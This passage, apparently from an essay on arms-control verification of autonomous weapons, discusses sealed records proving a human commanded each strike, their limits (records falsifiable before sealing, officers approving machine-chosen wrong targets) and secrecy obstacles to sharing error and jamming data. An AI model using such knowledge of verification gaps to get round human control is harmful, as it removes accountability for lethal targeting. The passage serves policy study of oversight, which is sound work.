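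The evidence would still have gaps. The hash shows that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but not that the record was genuine when it was sealed. A munition that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand, so both codes would come from equipment on the owner's side. Altmann says that ways of cheating need systematic study and that the devices still need development and testing.

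Even an authentic record would show only that a person gave a command. If B's approvals launched strikes directly, the officers who caught at most 5% of its errors could produce a valid record for each of the 190 wrong targets. Gubrud and Altmann set a stricter standard, requiring a commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could look for signs of such independent judgment in the video and the decision times, but they would have to infer what the officer understood.

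To estimate an override probability, outsiders would need data on error rates, missed errors and link failures, which is the information an enemy would most want. A list of the errors that B's officers miss would show an enemy how to deceive them, and a record of A's link failures would show where jamming works. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the general worry that openness can reveal weaknesses for an adversary to exploit. They propose that states agree on which model weights, code, training data and logs to share, but admit that the difficulty of getting every advanced military power to do so currently seems insurmountable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects political will and privacy to be major obstacles even to inspecting weapons factories, where inspectors would have something physical to examine.

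Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by giving the codes to an intermediary they trust, which could later confirm that a recording is authentic. A state accused of letting a machine choose a target could then release the record of that attack and keep the rest secret.
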